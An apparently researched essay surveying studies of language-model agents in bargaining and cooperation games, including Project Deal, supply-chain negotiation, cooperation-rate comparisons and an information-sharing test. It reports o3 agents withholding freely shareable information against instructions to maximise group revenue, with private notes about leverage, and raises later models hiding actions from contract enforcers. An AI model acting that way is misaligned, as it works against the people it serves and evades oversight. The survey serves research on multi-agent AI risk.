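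Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Only one, in which every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, led to real exchanges. In two of the others, each employee had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

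The comparison between models therefore comes from deals that nobody carried out, although the employees rated the deals before learning which version was real. It is good evidence that differences in bargaining skill extend to goods that people own and want to sell, but weak evidence about conflict. Anthropic describes the project as a pilot with self-selected participants in a market that was not especially competitive or adversarial. As in the grocery test, little was at stake if talks failed, since at worst someone kept an item such as a bicycle.

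### Errors that shrink

Simple mistakes tend to become rarer as models improve. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, money-losing contracts almost disappeared among the stronger models. Ignoring delay, agents realised 91.0 percent of the possible surplus in the weakest tier, 96.4 percent in the middle tier and 98.9 percent in the strongest. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 3.7 times as much surplus as GPT-4o-mini, which did worse than a simple rule that conceded on a fixed schedule. A forecast based on the mistakes of weak models will probably be too pessimistic.

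However, greater capability does not remove every inefficiency. In the supply-chain test, better models avoided bad contracts but lost the benefit by haggling for longer. The strongest tier took 3.25 rounds to agree, compared with 2.75 for the weakest. After subtracting losses from delay, the strongest agents realised 65.3 percent of the possible surplus and the weakest 65.4 percent.

Some apparent skill also depends on familiarity with the game. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a model that recognised well-known games on unnamed payoff tables in which one player's gain was the other's loss. It succeeded on 34 percent of tables with two actions per player and on 2 percent of those with five. Training on tables with two or three actions raised success on new tables with five to seven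 actions from 2 to 61 percent, so developers can partly close this gap.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across 144 games. As the games became more complex, the models without step-by-step reasoning departed from equilibrium play about as much as people did, but a reasoning model departed from it much less. Disputes between advanced systems would be far more complicated than these games, so errors that no longer appear in simple games could reappear in those disputes.

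### Dispositions that drift

Willingness to cooperate shows no such steady trend. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were fairly similar in how well they coordinated and how many steps ahead they reasoned. But in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated anywhere from 1.5 percent of the time (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). Two companies' smaller models moved in opposite directions over three generations:

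| | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| Google's Flash models | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

Extrapolating from either company's models in 2024 would have led to wrong predictions about the other's. Size may matter as well as generation, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. But most of the larger models played only scripted opponents, and only once for each combination of game and opponent, while the smaller models also played each other. An agent that returns cooperation will cooperate more often with more cooperative partners, so any difference between large and small models partly reflects the opponents they faced.

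A model's average cooperation rate can also hide how it will act in the last round, when nobody can punish it afterward. In games that the models knew would end after ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the tenth. Cooperation in these games also does not predict how hard a model bargains. When the smaller models bargained with each other, they demanded between 32 and 51 percent of the total, regardless of how cooperative they were elsewhere. Affonso says nobody has yet tested whether the differences between models carry over to natural-language negotiations with real economic stakes.

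These differences shrink when the prompt tells agents to maximise their own points. CoopEval used such a prompt, and the newer models almost always defected in its single-round games. A model's tendency to cooperate may therefore be a default that a one-sentence instruction can override.

Kundu and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic linked greater capability to more favourable views of evidential decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. If the trend continues, stronger models could be more willing to cooperate with near-copies of themselves, even when they play only one round and care only about their own payoff.

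### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents with no conflict of interest. Ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could request any piece and send copies of its own, both for free. A public directory listed who held each piece. Each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, but the instructions told all of them to maximise the group's total revenue. The right policy for each agent was therefore to request the pieces it needed, send the pieces others requested, and submit each task once it was complete.

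Agents that followed this policy perfectly completed 204 tasks. The researchers ran eight models five times each, then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, the agents only had to answer them. When the system answered every request, the agents only had to ask and submit. These are some of the results, as percentages of perfect play:

| | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated |
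|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The last column shows that o3 could do the work when it got the information. Its agents often chose not to send any, and 39.3 percent of their private notes mentioned withholding or leverage. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

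The answer to the title's question is less dramatic than the contrast between o3 and o3-mini suggests. General capability was almost unrelated to performance across the eight models, with a correlation of 0.16. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to stand out from chance, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The advantage of o3-mini over o3 also nearly vanished when the system made the requests automatically. But o3-mini did much worse with automatic requests than when its agents made their own, so automation must have changed more than the number of requests, and results with automatic requests may not cleanly measure willingness to help.

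Other studies link stronger models to worse group results. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models sustained cooperation less well than traditional ones in public goods games, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can do worse as a group when resources are scarce. But the newer models in CoopEval defected with or without step-by-step reasoning, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

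### Does training explain how models bargain?

Some models behave differently from others even when the game and prompt are the same. When each model in the supply-chain test played both sides, buyers took an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. In Affonso's games, the company that made a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Training is the most likely cause, although companies' models also differ in other ways.

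*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the assistant trained from it. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining and other multi-round games, and the base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In single-round games, the assistants usually did better, and their predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium. Assistant training thus seems to make a model expect more textbook behaviour, which could mislead it about an opponent who bluffs or retaliates. However, the study tested predictions about people, and a model may not play the way it predicts people will.

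Incentives also affect how agents behave. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece of information they sent, a tenth of the value of a task, o3's output nearly tripled. In the supply-chain test, the delay costs stated in the prompt for each side accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the division of surplus that the design could explain. Aggressive instructions in Project Deal had no statistically significant effect on prices, after adjusting for the higher asking prices of the sellers who gave them. Unlike a stated cost of delay, which changes what an agent should accept, a request to be tough may change only the agent's tone.

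Training probably matters most where the payoffs leave an agent free to choose. In the information game, a selfish agent has no reason either to share or to withhold information. In a dispute over 100 units, the payoffs don't determine where in the bargaining range the parties should settle, so habits from training could strongly affect whether two agents make incompatible demands. If so, how often today's models fight would be a poor forecast of how often their successors will, and developers could change that rate by training negotiators differently.

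### Which findings carry over most easily

A single clear case can show that a failure is possible. The o3 agents' behaviour refutes the assumption that capable agents will share information whenever they lose nothing by it and their instructions favour it. Developers therefore have a reason to test later systems for the same fault, though they can't infer from this case how often they will find it. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for failures of this kind. DiGiovanni says it will focus on narrow, unambiguous mistakes instead of broad patterns of bargaining, partly because trying to correct a broad pattern could have large harmful side effects. DiGiovanni also writes that "it's unclear how well the evidence from current AIs will transfer to future AIs". If the tests prove uninformative, the group will put more effort into theory and into preparing for AI-assisted research.

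If current models can use a mechanism, more capable ones probably can too. The agents in CoopEval wrote payment contracts, voted on them and signed them without human help, and later models should be able to do the same. But later models might also be better at finding loopholes or at hiding their actions from whoever enforces the contract, so their ability to use a contract doesn't show that it would be secure.

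The direction of an effect is less dependable, because it can reverse with different opponents. Stronger models got better prices than weaker ones in Project Deal. In the supply-chain test, the buyer's share also fell, from 37.9 to 35.2 percent, when the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same seller. But the pattern did not hold between companies' models. Qwen3-Max, one of the most capable models in the test, kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' best models.

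The size of an effect is the hardest result to carry over, because it can depend on the model, the wording and even the software that records the answers. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reframed their bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 percent to at least 65 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. They had earlier reported a different result because of an error in their analysis. They also found that a limit on answer length had made some models return blank answers, which their software silently replaced with fixed moves. This invalidated their published profile of Kimi K2. They now limit their claims to behaviour in structured games.
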